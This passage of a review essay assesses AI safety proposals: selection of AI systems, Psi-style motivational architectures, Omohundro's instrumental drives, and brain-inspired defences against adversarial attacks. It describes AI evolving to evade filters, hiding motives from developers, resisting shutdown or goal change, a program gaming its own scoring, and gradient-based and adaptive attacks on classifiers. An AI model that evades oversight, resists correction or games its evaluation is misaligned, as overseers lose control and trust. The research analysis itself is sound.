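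In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to develop and release. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems to die out if they don't do what people want. Hendrycks would reply that a system that only appears useful may also sell well.

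A selfish AI might hide its motives from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness increased over many generations without the designers managing to select against it.

The experiments weaken the first objection. Mitri's robots started with random genomes and evolved to conceal food, and Ofria's programs evolved to evade a filter. Neither started with a selfish motive. The second objection holds up better, since Ofria noticed the problem and eventually found a filter that worked. But he noticed it because he could measure copying rates in the main population. A developer who could observe the unwanted trait only during tests might see nothing wrong.

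The debate resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Müller warned in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI systems would be "particularly hard to control". Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI is further from escaping human control than Müller and his co-authors suggest. Both sides consider an AI population dangerous if it reproduces without human control.

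The robot experiments support the view that designers can choose the selection pressure. Among unrelated robots, breeding from the best colonies instead of the best individuals was enough to replace misleading signals with helpful ones. But in the runs without working lights, this scheme produced the worst foragers of the four schemes, which Floreano and colleagues attribute to less efficient selection. A developer in a competitive market might be unwilling to accept a similar loss of performance.

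Colony performance was also easy to score, as the average time the robots spent at the food minus the time they spent at the poison. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how well an AI treats people. Breeders also won't always want gentle animals. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, and note that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

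If people had only incomplete control over which AI systems reproduced, selection would favor the systems that evaded that control. When an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in an infection, the resistant ones survive and multiply. Similarly, if people tried to delete unwanted AI systems that could copy themselves, the next generation would descend from the ones they missed.

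## Cognitive architectures with designed motivations

In the 2000s and 2010s, some researchers designed an agent's motives by hand instead of leaving them to selection. They worked on cognitive architectures, designs for a complete artificial mind that combines perception, memory, planning and motives. Several of them wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn to do most of what people do, and argued that human-like motives would keep it benign.

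Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, developed the most detailed set of motives in his Psi theory. He was trying to explain human behaviour and made no claims about safety. Joscha Bach later turned the theory into MicroPsi, an architecture for artificial agents. The open-source AGI project OpenCog adapted the same motivational system under the name OpenPsi.

### How a Psi agent decides what to do

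Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), describe their agent as a steam engine that drives around a simulated island. It has to find water for its boiler and oily plants to burn, and to stay away from places where falling rocks damage it. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. Each need works like a tank with a set point. The water and fuel tanks drain as the engine runs.
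2. Three more tanks track information. Certainty rises when events turn out as the agent expected, and competence rises when it succeeds at something. Affiliation rises when others signal that the agent is acceptable to them, as people do by smiling.
3. A tank below its set point produces a drive, which Bach calls an urge. The further the level has fallen, the stronger the urge.
4. The agent recalls what has filled that tank before and estimates its chance of managing it now.
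5. A selector multiplies the strength of each urge by the chance of success. The need with the highest product takes control of behaviour.
6. When a tank fills or drains noticeably, the agent strengthens its memory of what happened just before. In this way it learns which places to seek and which to avoid.

Suppose that every tank is full at 1 and all the needs count equally. The numbers here are invented, but the rule is Dörner's.

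| Need | Level | Shortfall | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Fuel | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Affiliation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Competence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The agent needs water more than company, but it looks for company because it is more likely to find company than water. If it can win approval only by helping another agent, it will help, which is how Dörner and colleagues derive altruism from the need for affiliation.

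Small changes to the numbers remove the altruism. After a lot of praise, the affiliation tank might stand at 0.95, and the product would drop to 0.04. Dörner and colleagues also mention that a designer could give survival needs more weight than information needs. With half the weight, affiliation would score 0.20 and the agent would go for water.

The competence need can cause harm directly. Any effective action fills the tank, including wrecking a telephone box, an example given by Dörner and colleagues. If a run of failures had drained competence to 0.2 and the agent had a 90% chance of smashing something nearby, the product would be 0.72, far above anything in the table. Low competence also makes a Psi agent hesitate and plan for longer, but breaking the telephone box fills the tank in the same way as repairing it.

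Approval has a similar weakness, because agents can learn what counts as approval from their group. Dörner and colleagues give the example of a punk who feels good when seeing someone else's mohawk. A need for affiliation therefore encourages an agent to follow its group's norms, whether or not those norms protect outsiders.

Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* describes each MicroPsi need by its weight, how fast it decays, and how strongly the agent reacts to satisfying or frustrating it. Different settings produce different personalities. An agreeable agent needs company often and suffers badly from rejection, so it avoids arguments. A designer might want an agreeable assistant, but such an assistant would also have a motive to withhold unwelcome facts.

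Bach writes that social rewards alone are often enough to make an agent cooperate, and that disapproval can discourage antisocial behaviour without material punishment. People also need approval, but disapproval alone did not keep participants contributing for long in the public goods experiment by Sparks and colleagues.

### What researchers ran

Most early tests compared Psi's behavior with that of people. Detje reports in *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* ("Introducing an Affiliation Need in PSI") that the agent and human volunteers handled the same simulated island similarly on many measures. Dörner could also reproduce the results of quite different individual volunteers by changing the agent's parameters.

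The Psi agent had so far lived alone on the island. Detje proposed adding the affiliation need to find out what kinds of groups would form, and listed both altruism and social conflict as possible results. The first stage would still include no other independent Psi agents, so it could not show how one would treat another.

Bach described the personality model as limited to simple simulations with several agents. For a later version of MicroPsi, developers labelled videos of actors with events such as success or rejection, and the model displayed the emotions that should follow. OpenPsi's developers applied it to characters in video games. This work shows that the motivational system runs and can produce lifelike behaviour. The mechanism is rated "tested only in part" because a safety claim would also require a matched control, measuring whether agents with an affiliation need do less harm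 than the same agents without it.

### Omohundro's case that goals breed other goals

The designers who made safety claims were mostly responding to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system the same instrumental goals, even if nobody programmed them in. These include gathering resources, staying switched on, and stopping anyone from changing its original goal, because a system with a changed goal would probably fail to achieve the original one. Omohundro wrote that without explicit goals to the contrary, AIs "are likely to behave like human ...".

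A Psi agent's drives, such as thirst, are built in and fade when satisfied, whereas Omohundro's drives follow from planning and have no level at which they are satisfied. Bach says explicitly that survival is not one of MicroPsi's needs. But an agent that must keep replenishing its water has a reason to stay in working order, and if it can plan far enough ahead, it also has a reason to take control of the water supply. Dörner and colleagues note that the needs for certainty and competence lead the agent to increase its control over its environment, so Psi's design includes one of the tendencies that Omohundro warned about.

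Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is sceptical of this line of thought, and holds that tales of AI wanting to survive and seize resources reveal more about people than about language models. That is a fair objection to stories in which a machine develops a will to live, but Omohundro's argument assumes only that the system plans towards a goal. It shows that such a system has an incentive to gain resources, but not how strong the incentive is or whether other motives would outweigh it. The phrase "without explicit goals to the contrary" leaves room for a designer to supply such motives.

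### Waser's moral emotions and Goertzel's better odds

In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), AI researcher Mark Waser proposed a hierarchy with one unchanging goal at the top, chosen to be best for everyone, including the machines. Reflex-like sensations and emotions at the bottom would enforce that goal. Waser claimed that this design would ensure reasonably correct behaviour even under error, malfunction and sabotage, which is one of the strongest architecture-level safety claims of the period.

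Waser (2014) argued in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* that a moral sense restrains people where reasoning would often let them cheat, because they can't simply switch off guilt or shame. Waser proposed that a machine should likewise have moral emotions that it can't edit.

Waser's evidence for the lock was Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Eurisko's author, Douglas Lenat, found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of rules credited with it. Because the rules could rewrite any safeguard, Lenat eventually had to prevent them from modifying a small part of the code.

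The Eurisko story is a good reason to protect whatever evaluates a machine's behaviour, but protecting it would also preserve any mistakes in its values. To address this, Waser proposed scoring each action by its effect on other individuals' ability to pursue goals that nearly everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement and community. Waser was still working out how to quantify these effects and had not built the system.

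Waser also used "safe" in an unusual sense. The proposed morality does not distinguish between human and machine minds, and Waser criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, for putting human needs first. A machine that followed the design perfectly might sometimes favour other machines over people.

Waser replied to Omohundro that intelligent beings learn to cooperate, because anyone who ignores others soon finds the villagers "gathering pitchforks and torches". Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked what would happen if an AI were too powerful for people to threaten. Waser maintained that a diverse society eventually does better than a single giant mind, but he admitted that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, which concedes the objection as far as safety is concerned. He therefore added another rule for the emotions to enforce, that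 no machine should want to be without equals.

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, made the more modest claim that nine techniques could make a friendly AGI more likely, and illustrated them with examples from OpenCog. One technique was architectural: a stable, hierarchical goal system. Others were teaching the machine ethics in stages, as one would a child, and ensuring that the early steps of self-improvement happened slowly. If a machine built this way turned out well, it would be hard to tell how much its motivational system had contributed.

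### Loosemore's weak constraints

Richard Loosemore thought that the frightening predictions about AGI applied to only one kind of architecture. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from an imagined AGI that is supposed to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Loosemore attributed this behaviour to machines that store their goals as explicit statements and use logic to work out how to satisfy them, so that one badly worded statement can lead to disaster.

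Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which a very large number of simple units influence one another through weak constraints, meaning preferences that others can outweigh. The units keep adjusting until they settle into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible. The machine's goals and thoughts would both emerge this way.

A small invented example shows why this might prevent absurd plans. Give "people have high dopamine" a weight of 5, and add ten other constraints with a weight of 1 each, such as that people consent, can move about and see their friends. The drip fully satisfies the dopamine constraint and breaks the other ten, for a total of 5. Building better parks achieves 40% of the dopamine effect and breaks none of the others, so it scores 2 + 10 = 12. (Loosemore's machine would not normally calculate such totals, but they indicate where it would tend to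 settle.)

If the dopamine constraint had a weight of 20, however, the drip would score 20 and the parks 18. The protection depends on the weights and on someone having included consent among the constraints. Loosemore points out that about seven billion swarm-type intelligences already existed, namely people, but no logical AGIs. People get their constraints from human biology and upbringing, though, and a machine with the same type of architecture could have quite different ones.

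Loosemore also argued that the nanny contradicts itself, because an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it could go ahead only by treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and predicted that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm. The machine makes itself "safe" in the abstract of the 2014 paper, but only "(probably) safer" in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the essay.

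The most important reply comes from a commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the essay. The commenter points out that a machine can doubt all its beliefs without doubting its goal, because a goal is not a belief that could turn out to be false. Suppose the goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a recorded pattern as closely as possible. The machine may fully understand that its programmers meant something else, but that doesn't change how closely the chemistry matches. Similarly, people still like cake after learning that a sweet tooth evolved to lead our ancestors to ripe fruit.

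Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal is to do what its designers meant. If they protest, that is evidence that it has misread the goal, and a machine aware of its own fallibility should stop. But that machine is safe because of the content of its goal, which a logical architecture could have and a swarm could lack. The prediction that a dangerous machine would repair itself has the same problem, since the machine would need to care about its designers' intentions already.

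A machine that doubts its conclusions would still find resources useful, if only to check them. Loosemore was therefore wrong to think the doctrine refutes Omohundro's argument.

Loosemore's argument was stronger on whether a machine could include code that checks its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it would do this before consulting them. If the machine needs permission for every action, it needs permission for the rewiring too. Yudkowsky's objection holds if the machine is built to maximise approval, but is much weaker if the machine must get approval before it acts.

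Loosemore did not build or test a swarm relaxation system, and wrote in a comment under *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the paper lacked the detail to explain how one would correct itself. Neither this claim nor Waser's was ever tested. Today's large language models are distributed networks without an explicit list of goals, so they are closer to Loosemore's preferred type than to the logical one. Their developers still spend much effort correcting their behaviour after the main training, which is a hint that a distributed design does not supply good motives by itself.

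### Drives written from a person's instructions

Recent work in robotics keeps the drives but takes some of them from the user. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, built a system for robots that learn new skills on their own. Their robot has built-in needs, as a Psi agent does, and receives further drives in these steps:

1. The user makes a request in ordinary language, with or without a picture of the desired result.
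2. A language model rewrites the request precisely and asks questions until the user confirms that it has understood.
3. The model then breaks the request into "missions", which are end states such as having the red apple on the right side of the table. Each has a weight.
4. Another language model writes a drive for each mission, as a formula that equals zero when the robot has completed the mission and grows with the distance from it.
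5. The robot learns actions that reduce its drives.

The drive for the red apple was max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position from left to right. An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and one beyond 0.5 gives zero. Anyone can read this formula and look for mistakes, which is an advantage over a motive hidden in a large network. It also has an obvious loophole, since the drive would be zero if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge and the robot still registered its position.

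The confirmation step resembles the checking code that Loosemore discussed. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also give the robot a drive to seek clarification, and the user decides when to stop. But the conversation happens before the robot starts work, so the user may never hear about a faulty formula that appears later.

The researchers tested the system on three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague requests for each task and measured how close in meaning the system's final description came to an ideal one, on a scale where 1 means identical. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Dialogue with the user raised the scores to a high and stable level on all three tasks. Pictures made little difference to the final score but shortened the conversation from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3.

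An expert then checked whether the formulas were correct and reached zero only under the right conditions. The stacking task went worst, with 6 failures in 15 attempts. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues traced such failures mainly to descriptions that were still ambiguous. They noticed that these descriptions often produced different formulas from run to run, and suggest using this variation as a signal to ask the user more questions.

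In the last experiment, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently finished in three or four steps, close to the minimum. The experiment compared it with a robot that only explored whatever was new to it.

"Alignment" in these experiments means that the robot does what the user asked. The system can refuse a request that the robot cannot carry out, but the researchers did not test it with harmful requests. They also did not measure side effects or compare the drives with another way of giving the robot the same instructions. The results show that people can give a motivational system a purpose fairly reliably if the system asks them questions, but whether robots built this way are safer has not been tested.

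Some researchers on the same project do not expect a robot's motives to make it safe. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) that full alignment is impossible because people disagree about values, change them over time, and can't express all their exceptions to a machine. They also doubt that anyone can build a machine with its own moral sense, as Waser planned to do. They compare robots to animals, which people live with safely by learning what each kind can do and arranging their surroundings to suit.

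They propose introducing robots in stages, but have not yet tried this. Developers would first make a robot's abilities clear to the people around it, and experts would decide where it may be used. The robot would then learn under supervision in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, and only behaviour that proved acceptable there would be allowed in private homes. At each stage, somebody would have to justify the remaining risk to the people exposed to it, and could withdraw the robot if the risk proved greater than expected.

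## Vision systems modelled on the brain as a defence against adversarial examples

Image classifiers are easier to test than robots with drives or moral emotions. Anyone with a copy of a classifier can try to fool it and count its mistakes, but there is no agreed way to measure whether such a robot behaves well. Researchers have proposed many classifiers that copy part of an animal's visual system. The three described here, all retested by outsiders, borrow from the branches of nerve cells, the visual cortex and the small movements of the eye. The safety claim is that their architecture will make them resist adversarial examples without training on any.

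### How attacks and adversarial training work

An attacker who has a copy of a network can calculate its gradient, which shows how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would raise or lower the network's error. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

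Small shifts in pixel values can change a network's output a lot because the network adds up many inputs. Suppose a unit sums the 784 pixels of a small image, giving each a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every other pixel by 0.1, the sum rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by about 0.14. A network can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail against an attacker.

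In adversarial training, developers alter images to fool the network and train it to label them correctly. They have to keep producing new altered images throughout training, because the network's weaknesses change as it learns. This requires much more computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A design that was robust from the start would avoid both problems.

### Saturated units and the missing gradient

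*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) starts from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Parts of a dendrite act like switches, so only about 10 to 100 inputs can add up linearly. A switch far from its threshold doesn't respond to a small change in its input, which might explain why small changes to an image don't fool people.

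Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites directly. They trained ordinary networks with a penalty that pushed each unit into saturation, the flat part of its response curve. One of their networks used sigmoid units, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input z increases:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of this curve is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0 and almost zero at either end. Training penalised each sigmoid unit by this slope, so it favoured units with very large positive or negative inputs.

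The tests used handwritten digits and a one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white. The attack cut the accuracy of a small convolutional network, a standard type for images, from 99.35% to 5.62%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 83.83%, and saturation raised it to 98.45% with almost no loss on ordinary digits. Longer attacks usually fooled an ordinary network within ten steps, but in some cases they failed against a saturated one even after 30 million steps.

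Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own saturated sigmoid network and got a similar result, 96.6% accuracy under the one-step attack. But more than 98% of the values in this network's gradient were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every gradient value was zero, so the attack had not changed the image.

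A single sigmoid unit shows how this happens. The gain is a multiplier on the unit's input.

| Gain | Input to the curve | Output | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | About 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One tenth | 4 | 0.982 | About 0.018 |

At full gain, the output is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The calculated slope is then 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the attacker has no slope to follow. At a tenth of the gain, the output is still close to 1, but the slope is large enough to calculate.

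Brendel and Bethge used this trick on the whole network. They turned down the gain to calculate the gradient, used it to alter the images, and tested those images on the original network at full gain. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar correction cut the accuracy of a second network, with a different kind of unit, from 98.0% to 8.4%.

This is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker, while nearby adversarial examples still exist. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that researchers later found gradient masking behind many other proposed defences. Exposing it takes an adaptive attack, which is designed around the particular defence. Nayebi and Ganguli's 30 million steps were not adaptive in this sense because they followed the same gradient, and extra steps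 help little if the gradient gives no useful direction.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code and said they could not be certain that their attack would succeed against the original networks. They also did not rebuild the convolutional network that scored 98.45%, so nobody in this exchange refuted that score. However, it came from the kind of attack that had failed for the wrong reason in the reproduction. The verdict is "tested and failed" for the networks that outsiders could examine.

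### A fixed model of the visual cortex

The next design copied the brain much more closely. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to withstand weak attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85.

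They then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a model of V1 and called the result VOneNet. The V1 model has 512 filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The filters' settings come from published measurements of monkey neurons and stay fixed during training. Half the filters imitate V1's simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and the rest imitate its complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in the stripes' position. The model also adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, because a real neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears. The later layers learn in the usual way.

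The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for versions of a widely used network called ResNet50. The attack column gives the average accuracy under six versions of PGD.

| Network | Ordinary images | Weak attacks | Noise, blur, snow and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

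The V1 front end did almost as well as adversarial training under attack, did better on everything else, and did not increase the computation needed for training. To guard against gradient masking, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every attack step, because the noise makes each one unreliable. They also confirmed that attacks did more damage with more steps or a larger limit on perturbation size, and that accuracy eventually reached zero.

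The main weakness of the tests was that the attacks were so small. Where the attacks were limited in how far they could change each colour value, the limit was either one step or a quarter of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it could not record a quarter-step change. By comparison, RobustBench allows 4 steps for ImageNet and 8 for smaller images.

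Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test with the usual limit of 8 steps. They used a small three-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. As an alternative to V1, they tried a front end made of wavelets, which are standard mathematical filters that pick out patterns of different sizes and orientations and use no monkey data. After the wavelets, they added noise whose strength does not depend on the response.

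| Network | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 front end, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, plain noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, half as much plain noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, adversarial training scored more than three times as high as the V1 front end. The wavelets also scored much higher than V1 under these attacks. With the stronger noise, they lost accuracy on ordinary images, but with half as much noise they came within 2.4 points of V1 on those images and scored more than twice as high under attack.

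V1 scores slightly higher than adversarial training in the last column, but a network is only as robust as its score against the most damaging attack within the limit. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists two versions of PGD among AutoAttack's four methods, so AutoAttack normally does more damage than PGD alone. When the noisy networks score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples that PGD found. The lower figure in each row is 9.5% for V1, 24.8% for the wavelets with stronger noise, and 26.2% for adversarial training. A better attack might reduce the first two further.

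Su and Kempe describe the V1 front end's robustness as slight but genuine, because the same small network without it scored zero. They tested the design on a different network and different images, so the original VOneNet might have done somewhat better at this attack strength. The broader claim that a V1 front end can rival adversarial training still failed against attacks of standard size. The front end provides a smaller benefit over an undefended network, mostly against very faint changes to the image.

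### Whether the monkey data mattered

Even a small benefit would be interesting if it came from the biology. Dapello and colleagues had already tested this with matched controls, each changing one part of the V1 model. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, far more than any other change. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the natural range, instead of following the monkey measurements, raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, within the margin of error.

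The noise mattered a great deal, but adding it to a standard ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and damaged images combined. The filters therefore contribute something too, although their exact cortical settings apparently did not matter much.

The best evidence for the cortical settings comes from Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They trained four networks with settings that followed the monkey data and four with evenly spread settings. On damaged images, the networks with evenly spread settings were 8.72% less accurate in relative terms, and they did worse on all 15 kinds of damage. But both groups had the noise removed, and neither was tested against attacks, which, unlike snow or blur, are designed to exploit a network's weak points. The later front end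 in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which also models the stages before the cortex, leaves out the noise too.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) helps explain how noise protects a network. With noise, an image produces a cloud of possible responses instead of one. A small attack moves the response to a place the cloud already covers, where the later layers have learned to handle it, but a larger attack moves it outside the cloud. More noise makes the cloud big enough to cover the effects of larger attacks, but the clouds for different objects then begin to overlap, and the network makes more mistakes on ordinary images. This would explain why VOneNet held up against a change of one step and did badly against a change of eight.

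The same study tested the idea on hearing. A network that recognised spoken words became almost as robust as an adversarially trained one when the researchers added plain noise after a model of the inner ear. Some of the benefit remained when the noise was present in training but switched off during the attack, so gradient masking by the noise can't explain that part.

In their image networks, plain noise worked about as well as noise modelled on neurons when the two were equally strong. Su and Kempe's V1 front end scored almost zero under PGD with plain noise, which seems to conflict with this result. However, the plain noise they tried had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, while the neuron-like noise had one of at least 0.76 by their formula. The amount of noise, rather than its biological form, may explain the difference in their scores.

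*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compares two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network. One had a V1 front end. The other, a control with no basis in biology, had only a correction for aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network shrinks an image without smoothing it first. Both resisted attacks better than the original AlexNet, and by about the same amount.

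VOneNet was inspired by a correlation between a network's similarity to V1 and its robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also finds this correlation, but its title presents robustness as the cause. The original comparison of 30 networks gives good reason to take that direction seriously, because the adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any others, though nobody had trained them to resemble it. VOneNet also matched V1 about equally well with and without noise, while its robustness changed enormously, which suggests that similarity to V1 does not by itself determine robustness.

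V1 may be the wrong part of the brain to copy. It detects edges and bars, and *Monkey upload* describes it as highly sensitive to slight changes in an image, which is a reason to train networks to match several stages of macaque vision instead. Matching the brain's responses more closely may also add little robustness. Guo, Lee and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, cited in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, that adversarially trained networks may already have internal responses as robust as the corresponding ones in the brain. If they are right, something else must explain why people resist adversarial examples.

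### Ensemble everything everywhere

The third defence is based on eye movements. Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. The usual explanation is that these stop the image from fading. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) suggested that they also make vision robust, because the brain never has to rely on a single fixed picture. The paper also draws on the way an object looks more or less blurred depending on where it falls in the field of view.

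Their classifier imitates this by making four copies of an image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and then processes all four together.

The other half of the defence does not come from biology. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an attack which makes a network label a dog as a car mostly fails to fool its middle layers, whose responses still fit a dog. So they let several layers vote. To stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result, they borrowed an idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose five layers give "car" scores of 9, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and all give "dog" a score of 2. "Car" wins on the average, by 2.2 to 2. If only the third-highest score for each label counts, "dog" wins by 2 to 1. (The real method, called CrossMax, first adjusts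 the scores to a common scale.)

Without any adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, comparable with the top three models of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it scored about 48%, which was a record. Changes that fool an ordinary network look like random noise, but attacks on this one produced recognisable features of the wrong label, as if the network was using the same features as a person.

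Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. The random changes to the image made the network's error jump up and down between neighbouring images, so the gradient rarely pointed towards an adversarial example. CrossMax added to the problem because the layer with the deciding score keeps changing during an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had counted this as an advantage, but it disrupts the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

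An existing check would have revealed that the original attack missed adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the same attack. It succeeded in only 60% of cases.

They then built an adaptive attack from known techniques, using networks trained with the published code. Rows four to six each add something to the row above.

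| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at a copy that averages the layers' votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, more steps, another measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

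Attacking a simplified copy of the network, with an average in place of CrossMax, lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10, more than any other change to the attack, and by 12.4 points on CIFAR-100. Images that fooled the copy usually fooled the real network too. For the last stages, Zhang and colleagues averaged up to 100 gradients at each step, ten times as many as Su and Kempe used against their noisy networks. This difference is a reason to treat the remaining scores of V1 and the wavelets as upper limits.

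A classifier that gave every picture the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so 10.9% shows almost no robustness. The 13.6% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% that such a classifier would get there, which suggests that a little of the robustness is real. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images, which is enough to detect a fall of fifty percentage points but too few to measure a difference of two or three. The claim of high robustness failed for the version that outsiders could obtain. Zhang and colleagues could not retest the larger networks behind the 72% figure, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

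The critics also made a serious mistake. An earlier version of their report, by four of the seven, contained attacks that changed the images by up to ten times the permitted amount, and Fort found the bug. The program ran its attack in several stages and measured each stage's change from the result of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so five stages with a limit of 8 could add up to a change of 40. The corrected report includes results that the other three researchers had obtained separately. For the corrected PGD attack, one program now saves the altered images and another checks them against the original defence.

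Zhang and colleagues still saw uses for the method in generating and interpreting images. On robustness, they wrote that arguments from human vision can help build intuition but are "by no means a trustworthy signal".

### The defence that survived

Researchers have scrutinised adversarial training in the same way for years. Zhang and colleagues name it as the exception among defences that rely on experiments alone, and add two approaches that come with guarantees. One calculates a level below which no attack can push accuracy. The other, randomised smoothing, trains a network on noisy images and combines its predictions on perhaps a thousand noisy copies of each picture. It uses noise, as VOneNet does, but its guarantee comes from statistics, not from any similarity to neurons.

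Adversarial training has improved a great deal. *VanillaBench* covers 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and reports an average accuracy of 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust reaches 75.3% and classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without this kind of defence fall below 10% under AutoAttack.

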